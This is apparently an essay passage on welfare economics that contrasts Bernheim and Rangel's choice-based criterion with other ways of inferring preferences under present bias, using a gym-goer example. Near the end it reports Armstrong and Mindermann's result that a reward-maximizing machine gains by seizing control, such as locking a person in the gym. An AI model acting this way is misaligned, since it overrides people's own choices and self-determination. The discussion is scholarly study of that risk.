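Bernheim and Rangel argue that choices deserve respect because they are choices, whether or not they reveal an underlying objective, and they prefer not to favor some of a person's conflicting choices over others. Bernheim defends this view against attempts to infer or measure well-being directly. Under their criterion, one option is better than another only if the person never chooses the other when both are available.

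If we count only single, binding decisions, the gym-goer prefers 36 minutes to anything shorter and an hour to anything longer, no matter when they decide. Only sessions between 36 and 60 minutes remain unranked.

The criterion ranks far fewer options with long delays if we also count decisions made in stages. For a sophisticated person with quasi-hyperbolic discounting, Bernheim and Rangel prove that plan A is better than plan B only if A, with a weight of (βδ)^t on utility t steps away, is worth more than B with the usual weights. Suppose β is 0.95 per day, a value they mention, and δ is so close to 1 that we can ignore it. A reward in 30 days is then better than a reward today only if it is worth at least 4.7 times as much. A reward in a year would have to be worth about 135 million times as much.

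These figures are so high because small temptations can compound. On the 29th day, the person would take slightly over 95% of the reward immediately rather than wait one more day. Foreseeing this, they would take 95% of that amount on the 28th day, and so on back to today, when they would accept about 21% of the original reward. Since they can end up choosing the small reward, it doesn't count as worse under the criterion. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that the criterion may be useful for short-term procrastination but not for retirement saving.

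To rank more options, they consider ignoring decisions made in stages, on the common view that only a single decision reflects one coherent perspective. They prove that, in that case, the best way to spread an ordinary budget over time is the one the person prefers at the first moment. If the first period is short, this is nearly the long-run criterion.

The gym example shows where this result comes from. Suppose the hour tomorrow comes with an extra cent today. By tomorrow it is too late to choose whether to have the cent, so only today's choice compares the two packages, and today the person picks the hour. The plan is therefore taken as the person's preference because nobody can observe how the person would weigh the past once it is over. This missing evidence is a weak reason to let the first choice override later ones.

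Bernheim and Rangel also allow a choice to be disregarded if independent evidence shows that the person misunderstood their options. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look left before stepping into the road, when the traffic is coming from the right. These visitors don't prefer to be hit, since they stay out of the road when they notice the traffic. In this sense, a choice is a mistake if the person misperceived the options and chooses differently when better informed.

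With present bias, this test unexpectedly casts doubt on the choice made in advance rather than the one made in the moment. A gym-goer who knows exactly what an hour of exercise would require and what benefits it would bring, and still leaves after 36 minutes, has not misperceived anything. But a naive person who buys a membership has misjudged how they will use it. *How Are Preferences Revealed?* (2007) lists broader warning signs that choices may not match a person's interests: passive choice, complexity, limited experience, marketing by third parties, and choices between present and future. An observer who relies on the last sign already assumes much of what is in dispute.

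### Giving each self equal standing

Some economists treat a person at different times as several selves whose interests can conflict. Rasmusen (2012) describes how Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi used this idea to justify cigarette taxes, by treating the harm smokers do to their later selves like harm to other people. But their model maximises the first self's utility, so it doesn't give the selves equal standing.

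To see what equal standing would involve, we can split the gym-goer into three selves: one who plans, one who exercises, and one who enjoys the benefit the next day and no longer minds the effort. The table compares the session lengths, in minutes, that count as best under each standard.

| Standard | Biased person, β = 0.6 | Unbiased person, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run criterion | 60 | 60 |
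| Choice in the moment | 36 | 60 |
| Bernheim and Rangel, binding decisions only | 36 to 60 | 60 |
| No change that all three selves would welcome | 36 or more | 60 or more |
| Highest total for the three selves | 82.5 | 90 |

The last two rows are hard to accept. An unbiased person plans to exercise for an hour, does so and never changes their mind, yet adding up the selves' utilities would make them exercise for 90 minutes. Requiring all the selves to agree is safer, but it can't rule out a three-hour session, because the self who enjoys the benefit would object to any cut. These results assume that later selves don't care about the past, an assumption Bernheim and Rangel criticise because no choice could test it. Their own criterion gives the ordinary answer when the bias disappears.

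### When favouring the present is reasonable

The measured β describes a pattern in someone's behaviour but doesn't identify its cause. Ericson and Laibson (2018) introduced the term "present-focused preferences" for all models in which people prioritise what they experience now. Present bias is one special case, and others involve no reversals or wish for commitment.

Risk could explain the gym-goer's reversal, as it could explain reversals over money, but only if something happened overnight to increase their doubt about the benefit of exercise. If they think exercise has only a 60% chance of doing any good, 36 minutes is the right amount, which would explain a short session. But if they had the same doubt the night before, they would also have planned to exercise for 36 minutes, and there would be no reversal.

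Feelings are harder to dismiss. The person may appreciate how unpleasant the effort is only while making it, in which case the plan was the mistake. An experimenter could test this by having people make binding plans for the next session right after finishing one. If they now plan 36 minutes, they had probably underestimated the effort before. If they still plan an hour, ignorance of the effort is a less likely explanation. O'Donoghue and Rabin also raise the possibility that people enjoy looking forward to things. Someone who spends the week happily anticipating an hour's exercise benefits from the plan even if they cut the session short.

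### Evidence beyond the choices themselves

Behaviour fits many combinations of planner and reward, so the observer needs a normative assumption to choose between them. Armstrong has proposed several, each treating a particular kind of evidence as a sign of what a person really wants.

The simplest assumption is that people's regrets are sincere. In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong imagines someone who receives either a sword or an iPhone at random, and says they are happy with the sword or unhappy with the phone. If we trust what they say, they prefer the sword. They could still be thoroughly irrational if they meant to lie about their preference but failed. Letting them influence which gift they get helps test for this. If they repeatedly try for the sword and then say they are pleased with it, the simplest explanation is that they are rational.

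In the gym example, an experimenter could randomly hold some people to the hour, let others leave after 36 minutes, and ask both groups what they regret. Random assignment would reveal people who regret everything, a problem one of Armstrong's commenters raised. But the answers will probably depend on when the experimenter asks. Halfway through the hour, people may wish they had never agreed to it. The next day the effort is over, so even an unbiased person may wish they had done more. Politeness can also distort the answers, for example when a relative has just handed over the gift.

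We could instead ask people which choice they stand by. In a second post under the same title, *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong objects that people lie and misjudge themselves, and that a database of labelled lies wouldn't solve this because it would only contain more answers from people. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of the questions changes how people assess their own values. An experimenter can vary the order, the audience and the timing, and give more credence to answers that stay the same. But if someone endorses the hour when asked the night before and the 36 minutes when asked at the gym, their answers conflict in the same way as their choices.

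A third kind of evidence is what people generally regard as an error. Armstrong considers anchoring, in which hearing an irrelevant number changes how much someone will pay for a product. In his second case, the seller's insults or compliments change the amount in the same way, and in his third, the exchange is also broadcast to the world. He would call the first case a bias, the third perfectly rational, and the second something in between. The behaviour is the same in all three, so we judge them differently because of what we think ought to matter to people. We don't call it a bias when someone wants cereal in the morning and curry at lunch, because appetite is a good reason to choose differently.

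The dispute over present bias is about whether the nearness of effort is more like appetite or more like the irrelevant number. An experiment that moves only the date of the decision can show that nearness changes the choice, and a survey can show how many people think it should, but neither can show that the majority is right. Armstrong suggests that people dismiss small, isolated preferences as quirks because these preferences don't fit the stories people tell about themselves, so an observer who relied on common opinion could dismiss an unusual but real preference. One commenter noted that someone might enjoy discounting hyperbolically.

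The last kind of evidence is how the agent reaches its decision. One person may think about the benefit of exercise but give it only 60% of its value, while another leaves after 36 minutes because the benefit never fully comes to mind. Bernheim and Rangel make a similar distinction for addiction. They argue that cues associated with a drug disrupt the brain's forecasts of reward, so they prefer to rely on choices that addicts make when those cues are absent.

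An experimenter could remove distractions or remind the gym-goer of the benefit just before the choice. If the person then stays for the hour, inattention is a plausible explanation. But a vivid reminder may also make the benefit seem larger than it is. Even a complete and correct account of how the person decides would not show that they are wrong to give the future little weight, if they do so knowingly.

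### Whose values decide

One objection is that all these assumptions bring in the observer's own values. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves note that the way someone divides behaviour into preferences and errors carries information about that person's culture, personality and history. For example, an observer who admires self-discipline is more likely to see the 36 minutes as a lapse than one who admires spontaneity.

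Armstrong largely accepts this. In his view, normative assumptions are part of the definition of a person's reward, so they are neither correct nor incorrect, and we can only judge whether the definition is a good one. He adds that any machine trained on human data depends on human answers somewhere, and that some ways of using those answers work better than others. A commenter replied that Armstrong assumes there are no moral facts, and that if there are, an assumption about what someone really wants could be false.

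Bernheim and Rangel's more practical reply is that observers should say which choices they exclude, justify this with evidence about how people understood their options, and check whether the conclusions change when those choices are put back. This works well for anchoring, where almost everyone agrees on what the error is. For present bias, it mostly makes the disagreement visible, since the conclusion about a knowledgeable gym-goer changes from 60 minutes to a range of 36 to 60 minutes once the choice made in the moment is included.

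The label matters because, as Armstrong and Mindermann show, a machine that maximises a person's inferred reward gains by taking control whenever it models the person as irrational. In the gym example, a machine that uses the long-run criterion gains 0.08 by locking the door for an hour. Their model leaves out self-determination, as they admit, so it can't represent someone who wants to exercise for an hour but doesn't want to be forced to.

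*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) questions whether a single utility function can represent what people want, because some values are incommensurable and people construct many of their preferences as they go. If that is true of the gym-goer, they may have no settled preference between 36 minutes and an hour, in which case neither choice reveals one. Leaving those sessions unranked would then describe the person accurately, and further experiments would not help rank them.
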